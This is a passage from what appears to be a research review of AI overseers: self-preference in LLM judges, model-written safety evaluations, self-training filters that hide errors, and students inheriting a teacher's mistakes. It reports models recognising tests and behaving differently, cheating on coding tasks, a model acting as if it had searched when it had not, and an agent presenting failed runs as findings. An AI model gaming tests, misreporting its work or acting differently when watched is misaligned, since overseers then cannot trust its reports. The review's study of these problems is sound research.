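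These results are compatible with Stranges and Yang's. A judge should probably be updated during training only if its labels come from something outside it, such as a test or a constructed pair. Otherwise a frozen copy is safer for short training runs, because the writer and judge can't drift together toward answers in the model's own style. The same problem can affect a model that scores the judge's critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains such a model, which can lose accuracy as the critiques change, so at each step the method updates it on critiques from the examples with human feedback before using it on the rest.

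### A critic that scored well and taught nothing

Good scores on held-out examples don't guarantee that an overseer will be useful in training. *TraceForge* (Wang, October 2026) gives an example. Some AI companies hide their models' detailed reasoning and return only answers. Wang trained a generator to take an answer and write reasoning that leads to it, in the style of the Qwen models. He also trained a critic to tell genuine Qwen reasoning from the generator's, using 10,000 pairs of one genuine and one generated text.

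Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts. It still did well on held-out pairs, but its scores gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang gives no figures for this failure and does not say what the shortcuts were. Perhaps every generated text contained the same giveaway, such as an opening phrase. A critic that relied only on that phrase would do well on held-out pairs from the same generator. But it would score nearly all generated texts close to zero, so reward variance would again be too low to separate good texts from bad ones.

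The final critic was at least as large as the generator. Its initial training also stopped once it gave the genuine text a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated one, rather than pushing the two as far apart as possible. In each of five further rounds, the generator wrote 5,000 new texts. Those that fooled the critic became its training data, and the rest went into preference pairs for the generator. A separate judge, GPT-6.1-SOL, estimated how likely each text was to be genuine. The generator's average rose from 0.54 to 0.68, against 0.66 for genuine texts. When the critic picked the best of four, the average was 0.82. Generated texts can't be more genuine than real ones, so the critic and the judge were probably responding to some of the same surface features, and neither was checking whether the reasoning was correct.

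Wang's conclusion that a smaller model can't judge a larger one is too strong, because Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DeepCritic, trained on correctness labels, improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model. TraceForge's critic, by contrast, learned only to recognise who wrote a text, a task with many easy shortcuts. A developer could catch such a failure earlier by testing the critic on texts from a later version of the generator and by checking whether its scores differ among several texts written for the same answer.

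## Can a model write the tests used to judge models?

To find out whether a reviewer approves unsafe path checks or a chatbot flatters its users, developers need test questions that bring out the behaviour. Writing them by hand is slow, and models now write many of them. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 research programme, cites an estimate that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in one public database contain model-written questions. The model being tested, a stronger model or a person can write the test, so developers again face the choice between a model's own text and a stronger model's.

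### The first large collection

Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, popularized the approach with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). To test whether a model seeks power, for example, the researchers described the behaviour and gave a language model a few sample questions. The model wrote new ones, each with a choice of answers. A second model call labelled the answer that showed the behaviour. In much of the project, the researchers also used a second model's confidence in the label to discard doubtful items. Crowd workers who checked a sample agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more than they did for human-written questions.

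The project produced 154 datasets. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back, and more often expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More training on human feedback led models to express stronger political views and a greater wish to avoid shutdown.

The 2024 post re-examined 24,500 of these questions in 16 categories, about a third of them written by people. Some model-written items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. A few marked the answer with "(CORRECT)" or "(PICK THIS)" after one of the choices. In two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the answer key was entirely reversed.

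Human-written and model-written questions in the same category also gave different results. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. But power-seeking was one of the categories with a reversed key, and if the comparison used a reversed key for one of the two sets, the real gap would be 13 points rather than 63.

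A newer model narrowed the average gap to 2 or 3 points, but only after it received a list of topics taken from the human-written questions. Much of the original gap may therefore have arisen because the two sets covered different topics under the same name. The human-written questions were not clearly better, either. GPT-4o-mini gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

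### What models say and what they do

A deeper limitation is that most of these questions record only what a model says it would do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether such answers predict behaviour. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and each model's answers were very consistent.

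The same models then wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all the answers on the five traits, except that no judge rated answers from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
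| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either group's ratings. Guardedness is the clearest case, because observers could easily see which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

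A questionnaire can look valid when it isn't, as the results for responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) show. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would find a correlation of 0.53 and might reasonably trust it. The correlation with human ratings is 0.18, or 0.26 after correcting for noise in both measures. Adding more AI judges might not reveal the problem if they all share the same bias. The match between judges and self-reports stayed strong after Contreras controlled for answer length and formatting, so those don't explain it. But he calls the pattern suggestive. It appears in only one of five traits, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests).

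*The Quine Test* (2026) supports the wider doubt about self-reports. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and other models made choices after reading them. Their choices were no closer to those of the model described than when they were given a generic prompt.

Tests that put a model in a situation and record what it does avoid this problem. They still need correct answer keys, items that resemble real use, and coverage of failures the author would not think of. An author can be good at one of these and bad at another.

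### Answer keys and the author's advantage

Suppose a model writes 100 questions and an answer key that is wrong for 10 of them. If the same model takes the test and repeats its answers, it scores 100%, although only 90 of its answers are correct. A second model that also gets 90 right, but makes its mistakes on different questions, matches the key on only 80, so the test shows a 20-point gap between two equally accurate models.

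Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage, called self-bias, for seven models. Each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. Self-bias is then

B = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test)

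If a model scores 66% on its own test and the average is 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it scores exactly average on the human-written test, its relative score there is 1.00, and B is 0.10. The paper also estimates three possible causes separately. For wrong answer keys, the model wrote the answers to the human-written questions. For style, the model reworded those questions. For choice of topic, the model wrote the questions, and o3-mini, standing in for people, reworded and answered them.

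| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| From choice of topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts add up to more than the total because each was measured in a separate experiment. Wrong answer keys matter most in both subjects, and they are easier to fix than a model's choice of topics. Yuan and colleagues had the models reword one another's questions and revise their keys after seeing the others' answers, then gave more weight to the less biased tests. Self-bias fell to nearly zero, and the average correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

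Self-bias can also arise without an answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models each wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, and all three models translated them into English. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked among the three on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Writes the texts, independent program scores | Writes the texts and scores the translations |
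|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

When the models both wrote the texts and scored the translations, every model ranked itself first on average. This is partly because models favor their own translations when scoring, but writing the texts seems to contribute as well. In languages they know poorly, the models fell back on narrow, repetitive patterns that they could translate better than their rivals could. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated themselves heavily. The bias was smaller with the most varied quarter of each model's texts than with the least varied quarter. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, none had an advantage larger than 0.15 places in the ranking.

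Several other studies found no advantage for the author:

- *DevBench* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each write 684 coding tasks. After adjusting for the ability of the tested model and the type of task, models did not pass significantly more tasks from their own developer's model.
- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports a bias close to zero for tests by four model families, none of which came first on its own test.
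- In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on scenarios by GPT-4.1 as well as on scenarios by a different model.

*DevBench* has the strongest design of the three. The others rely partly on which model ranked first, which can miss self-bias because a weak model can have an advantage on its own test and still lose. The results are still fairly consistent. Self-bias seems to be largest when the model writing the test gets many answer keys wrong or writes in a language it barely knows, and small when the model is competent and something else determines which answers are correct.

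The main argument for having a stronger model write the test is that an answer key with few errors can't change scores much. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, any model's score changes by at most 2 points. Xu and colleagues also found that the three large models mostly agreed when they ranked three weaker ones, although GPT-4.1 favoured Qwen3-32B. Letting the tested model write the key is the worst choice, because it marks its own mistakes as correct. People make different mistakes from the tested model, but they may not be able to answer the hardest questions.

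### Do the items resemble real use?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, a model called the auditor invents the whole situation, including the user's messages and the results of any commands the tested model runs. To measure realism, researchers show a judge one of these transcripts and one from real use, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the test transcript as the real one, so 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart.

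Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested coding tasks in which the model could succeed only by cheating. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic versions.

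Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, found the same problem in conversations about sycophancy, where individual messages became more realistic but the overall storyline still revealed that it was a test.

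The tested model can help write the tests, because it can identify what makes it suspicious. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor wrote four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticised each version twice, the auditor revised it, and the copy picked the most realistic result. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

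The more realistic tests also revealed different failures. The original versions often stated the harm outright, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the harm was a small part of routine work, Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 looked better in the realistic tests, partly because they no longer led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

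However, a tested model given this role can steer the test away from its intended purpose. A judge's score for how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5. Its criticisms mentioned the test's specific aim only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A model could also deliberately exploit the role to pass the test, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

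A stronger auditor also helps. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote more realistic coding tests than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But human-written tests can also be unrealistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of standard evaluations as tests, including the human-written AIME problems, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

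Testers don't always want realistic scenarios. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every machine-generated scenario before use, and raters then scored a sample. The raters found rare edge cases less plausible, though such cases are essential for this kind of test.

### Does the set cover failures the author would not think of?

The closest evidence on coverage comes from software testing. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), five language models wrote tests for model-written code. Even when the models were given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that trigger the faults, their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults. However, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that on 29 real Python bugs, model-written tests detected more faults than human-written ones, though the model-written tests were about three times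 as long. Both sets ran about 85% of the code, so this common measure of coverage could not show which set was better. For example, a test can run the /safedir check on an ordinary path without ever trying /safedir_old.

Using a stronger model to write the tests doesn't solve this problem, because being able to answer a question doesn't mean the model will include it. Suppose a small reviewer often misses unsafe path checks. A much stronger model would never make that mistake, but might rarely test for it because the check is so easy for it. If only one in 1,000 of its items involves such a check, a set of 500 items has a 61% chance of including none (0.999⁵⁰⁰), even if every answer key is right. If one in 100 real code changes contains such a check, 500 randomly chosen changes have only a 0.7% chance of including none (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

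The small reviewer would write even worse tests in this case. If it doesn't identify the check as unsafe, it will rarely write a test item about it, and when it does, it may mark "safe" as the correct answer. The stronger model would correct that answer but might not write the item.

No published study seems to directly compare the coverage of tests written by strong and weak models. The 2024 post comes closest. It replaced Anthropic's early questions with new ones, written by much newer models using varied instructions. By the post's own measures, the spread of topics and wording rose by 2.9% on average, and the evenness of that spread fell by 1%. These measures are rough, but the newer models clearly did not produce a much broader test.

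Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor search for up to 235 turns instead of 30, and let it go back and try other approaches. The worst behaviour it found was more worrying than the worst found with the criticism method, but the transcripts were less realistic.

### Starting from real transcripts

A test built on records of real use depends less on anyone's imagination. *DevBench* partly follows this approach. Its task categories come from over a billion interactions with real developers, but models write the individual tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe another method, LURE, which replays a real session of an AI agent and adds a test request at the end.

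Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, keep more of the original. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Grader models then flag bad behaviour in the replies. The rate of bad behaviour is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use, and OpenAI can check that forecast after release.

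The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5.4 and three earlier models, and up to 20 kinds of bad behaviour. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Among the behaviours in this group that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. It did no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

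The method's best result concerns a failure that OpenAI was not tracking at the time. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A later audit of the simulated conversations found this behaviour, so the same audit could have caught it before release. The method was much less successful at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same. The forecast was 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of that error seems to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than from the use of old conversations.

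Such differences are a particular problem for a code reviewer that opens files and runs programs. Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the results of commands in coding sessions. At first, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, almost chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the codebase as it was at the time, records of earlier commands and read-only network services. The user's first message alone isn't enough. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor rebuild 50 real coding sessions from that message, the best win rate with a single method stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

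Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, but older public ones are still useful. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million real transcripts, and old transcripts can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. Developers still need invented scenarios for those cases, preferably with a strong model or a person checking the answer keys.

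## How do the errors of a self-trained overseer stay hidden?

Wrong labels distort a test, and they do more damage when they are also used to select an overseer's training data. An overseer that judges its own outputs may approve its own mistakes. The next version then learns from the approved outputs, and if the overseer also labels the held-out test set, the test won't reveal those mistakes.

### Making a mistake and then approving it

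Suppose a model writes the /safedir function with the unsafe check because it assumes that every path starting with /safedir is inside the directory. If the same model reviews the function, it will probably make the same assumption and approve it. In a comment on the forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a reader explains that a model judges an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the results, and that two attempts by one model agree more often than attempts by different models.

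Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is always right on 90 of them and wrong 90% of the time on the other 10, so it gives 9 wrong answers on average. If reviewing an answer amounts to attempting the question again, the model approves 90% of those wrong answers, or about 8. A different reviewer with the same 9% error rate, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would approve only about 0.8 of them.

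Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual and coding questions, where known answers or unit tests show who is right. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest, chose its own answer in 55% of the mathematics comparisons. When exactly one answer was correct and Qwen chose its own, that choice was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen still chose it in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. A judge like this looks reliable on average because it is seldom wrong, but it is unlikely to correct the errors it does make.

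### A filter that removes corrections

The errors become harder to fix when the model's verdicts determine its next training set. In an invented example, a model reviews 1,000 functions, 100 of which contain the /safedir flaw. It gives the right verdict 20% of the time on those 100 and 98% of the time on the other 900. After each review, the model reads the code again, and the review stays in the training set only if its second verdict matches the first. After training, the model is assumed to give each verdict as often as it appears in the remaining reviews of that kind of code.

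In round one, 20 of the 100 reviews of flawed functions are right ("unsafe") and 80 are wrong ("safe"). The second verdict matches 20% of the right reviews and 80% of the wrong ones, which leaves 4 right reviews and 64 wrong ones. The new reviewer is therefore right about flawed functions 5.9% of the time (4/68).

In round two, the reviewer writes about 6 right reviews and 94 wrong ones. The second verdict is now "unsafe" only 5.9% of the time, so on average 0.3 right reviews and 89 wrong ones remain. After training on these, the reviewer catches the flaw 0.4% of the time.

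Each round squares the odds of a right verdict, so they fall from 1:4 to 1:16 and then to 1:256. On the other 900 functions, the odds start at 49:1 and rise to 2,401:1 after one round. The filter therefore removes whichever verdict the reviewer gives less than half the time, even when that verdict is right.

There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for self-approval, and real training would not follow the arithmetic exactly. For example, the reviewer might learn disproportionately more from the four right reviews. Developers can also give the model outside information, as SCRIT does with reference solutions.

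### A score that rises while accuracy does not

Developers would normally notice the loss by testing each new version on held-out code. But if the original reviewer labelled that code, about 80% of the labels for the path flaw are wrong. The table continues the invented example and assumes that the held-out code contains the flaw equally often.

| | Right on the path flaw | Right on other code | True accuracy | Agreement with the original reviewer's labels | Agreement with the current reviewer's labels |
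|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| After round one | 5.9% | Almost 100% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| After round two | 0.4% | Almost 100% | 90.0% | 96.2% | 99.9% |

Accuracy ends slightly lower than it started, while both scores rise. A perfect reviewer would agree with only 90.2% of the original labels, so a developer relying on those labels would reject it in favour of the version that almost never catches the flaw. Relabelling the test set with each new version makes the score even more misleading, because it then measures only how consistent the reviewer is.

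Zhou's models learned from their own verdicts, and their scores rose while their accuracy stayed flat. Self-rewarding judges carry the same risk whenever developers measure progress by the judge's own scores. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that developers of search and text systems may similarly end up fitting them to a model evaluator's biases instead of real quality. It suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation only, but notes that different families train on overlapping text, so some bias may remain.

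### Favouring one's own text or preferring a better answer

Self-preference also appeared when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. The models may have favoured their own text, or they may have been unable to tell what made the human work better. Telling these explanations apart is the main difficulty in measuring self-preference.

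The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer, but a strong model should pick its own answer often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an estimate of how often it deserves to win:

DBG score = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate that gold judgements give the same answers)

The gold judgements are the majority verdicts of three other models. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The gold judgements gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's verdicts with Llama's instead would make Qwen look biased, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%. Small differences like this mean little, because the gold judgements matched human choices on only 74 of 100 test cases.

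When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of the same Llama model, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and 2.1 for the 14-billion one. The 41.7 could come from extreme self-preference or from guessing. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers about half the time, which gives a DBG score of 50 − 8 = 42 points.

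Writing style seems to explain part of the effect. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The judge may no longer have recognised its own style, or the rewriting may have removed features that the judge overrates in anyone's answers.

### The same test with another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the control that earlier studies lacked. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from a different model. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, its choice doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

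The table gives the average probability that a judge assigned to the worse answer. The figures for another model's answer are the first column minus the difference that Roytburg and colleagues report.

| Judge and task | Its own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
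| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

The smallest Qwen model gives both kinds of answer a probability of almost exactly one half, as a guessing judge would, so its DBG score of 41.7 points probably reflects guessing. The GPT-4 result comes from a repeat of a 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, who had found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more. With the control, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own.

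Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and the results of roughly half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias is concentrated in larger models and particular tasks. It is 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, though that figure comes from only 20 comparisons.

The control also weakens the case for having judges reason before giving a verdict, a popular remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they compared this with how often judges chose other models' wrong answers, and some Qwen judges showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it.

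Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used a different control on 20 models. They paired answers whose quality scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale, then compared how often a judge picked its own answer with a baseline from pairs without its answers. More capable models were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair. *Beyond the Surface* had found the opposite, perhaps because its measure counts guessing by weak models as bias. Asking judges to compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But two model judges set the quality scores, so any taste they share with a judge could make it look fairer or more biased than it is.

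These corrections matter more for a leaderboard than for a self-training filter. A judge that overrates every model's wrong answers equally gives its own developer no unfair advantage on a leaderboard. But a self-training filter examines only the model's own answers, so the relevant measure is how many wrong ones it approves. Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% would be a problem even if the judge rated other models' wrong answers just as highly.

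### What an authorship label does

A judge may also react to being told who wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* without using any model-written text. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Even so, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

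Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. But the selections differed in quality, and other judges tended to agree about which were good. The average self-preference was only 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and for how strict each judge was, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With those two included it was 0.18, but the effect was not significant in a model that allowed it to vary between judges.

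Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and added a label, which was false half the time.

| Real source | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and barely changed them for the rest, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. On research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

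A training pipeline that asks a model to review "your previous answer" may therefore inflate the scores it filters on. Leaving out that label has no downside, though Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with checkable answers, where the label may have less effect.

### Errors caught only in someone else's text

A chat format can act as a label as well, because it marks which words came from the user and which from the model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

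blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own reply) / (success with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial questions to competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models were able to correct many of these errors, but often did not when the text was marked as their own.

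Tsui had planted those errors. When models saw errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, now presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Around nine in ten went uncorrected whether they were presented as the model's own or as someone else's, as one would expect if the model makes the same misjudgement when it reads as when it writes. Hiding the author's identity can help it catch only the few that remain.

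Part of the blind spot seems to come from training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. The median number per example was zero in several common collections of training answers, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The 14 models were not reasoning models, so current overseers that reason at length probably have a smaller blind spot. But a self-training filter that keeps only reviews without a false start would remove examples of corrected errors.

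Starting a new session hides from a model that it wrote the text it is reviewing, but this made little difference in one study. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its reports that were right, was 27.1% when it reviewed in the same session and 28.6% when it reviewed in a new one. The difference was not significant.

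Two reviews by that model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may simply reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. But the errors found in two reviews by one model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models, which suggests that a model's second review misses some of the same errors as its first. Song could not verify some of the same-model records, so these comparisons are tentative.

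Self-review sometimes helps. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), it had opposite outcomes for Claude and Codex, probably because one already checked its work more thoroughly while writing and had fewer errors left to find.

### Filtering with an outside check

Self-training arguably goes wrong because of the filter, not because of who writes the text. Suppose the invented reviewer still writes all its own reviews, but the filter now runs the code and compares each verdict with the result. If the filter keeps every right review and 5% of the wrong ones, round one leaves all 20 right reviews and 4 of the 80 wrong ones. The new reviewer is right 83% of the time on the path flaw, and 99% after a second round. The right reviews start as a minority and become the majority because the check does not share the reviewer's mistake. Unit tests, proof checkers and known answers can all provide such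 a check, as earlier results with critics rewarded for matching known answers suggest.

An outside check still passes any error it does not test for. If the unit tests cover only ordinary paths, the unsafe function passes, and a filter based on those tests would treat "safe" as the correct verdict. Benchmark designers have met this problem too. The coding questions that Chen, Wei and colleagues used come from MBPP+, a version of an older benchmark with more demanding tests. Tests that the reviewer writes are likely to miss the same errors it does.

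A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the programmer wanted. For example, a model could give a valid proof that a function opens only files whose paths start with /safedir, and the function would still be unsafe.

Checking an overseer's verdicts against known answers doesn't catch correct verdicts that are supported by bad reasons, and DeepCritic's reward has the same weakness. Tests can also reward a reviewer for something other than finding a bug. In one case in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, a draft program failed only because the testing software couldn't read the code with formatting marks around it. The reviewer removed the marks and the program passed, so the result looked the same as if the reviewer had fixed a bug.

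No filter can teach the reviewer about a flaw that the reviewer never finds. There is usually no test for comments on design or clarity, so a model has to judge them, and its biases return.

Interpretation is also hard to check automatically. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the program ran and saved its results would have passed this work.

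## How do errors inherited from a teacher stay hidden?

A stronger teacher can show a student reviewer flaws that it would never find by itself. But the teacher also misses some flaws, and a student that copies it well learns to miss them too. If developers then grade the student by how often it agrees with the teacher, every copied mistake counts as a correct verdict.

### Agreement with the teacher as a measure

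Developers often grade students this way because a teacher's labels cost much less than human ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained judges on GPT-4's verdicts and scored them partly on agreement with GPT-4. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) also collected human labels, which make it possible to count the mistakes that student and teacher share. Its judge reads a set of instructions, such as a recipe, and decides whether it contains a failure serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal.

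Qwen3-8B was trained on about 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements and tested on 200 cases that three people had labelled. The student agreed with GPT-5 in 90.5% of cases and with the human majority in 80.5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 83.0%. Because only two verdicts were possible, these figures imply that GPT-5 also made 27 of the student's 39 errors.

| | GPT-5 matches the human majority | GPT-5 differs from it | Total |
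|---|---|---|---|
| Student matches the human majority | 154 | 7 | 161 |
| Student differs from it | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

If the student were scored against GPT-5's verdicts, it would appear to make 19 errors, although it made 39. The 27 errors it shares with GPT-5 would be missed, and 7 of its correct verdicts would be counted as errors because GPT-5 got those cases wrong. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 7. The student may not have learned all 27 from GPT-5, since Qwen3-8B may have made some of them before training. The human majority may also be wrong in some cases, as individual annotators agreed with the others only 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

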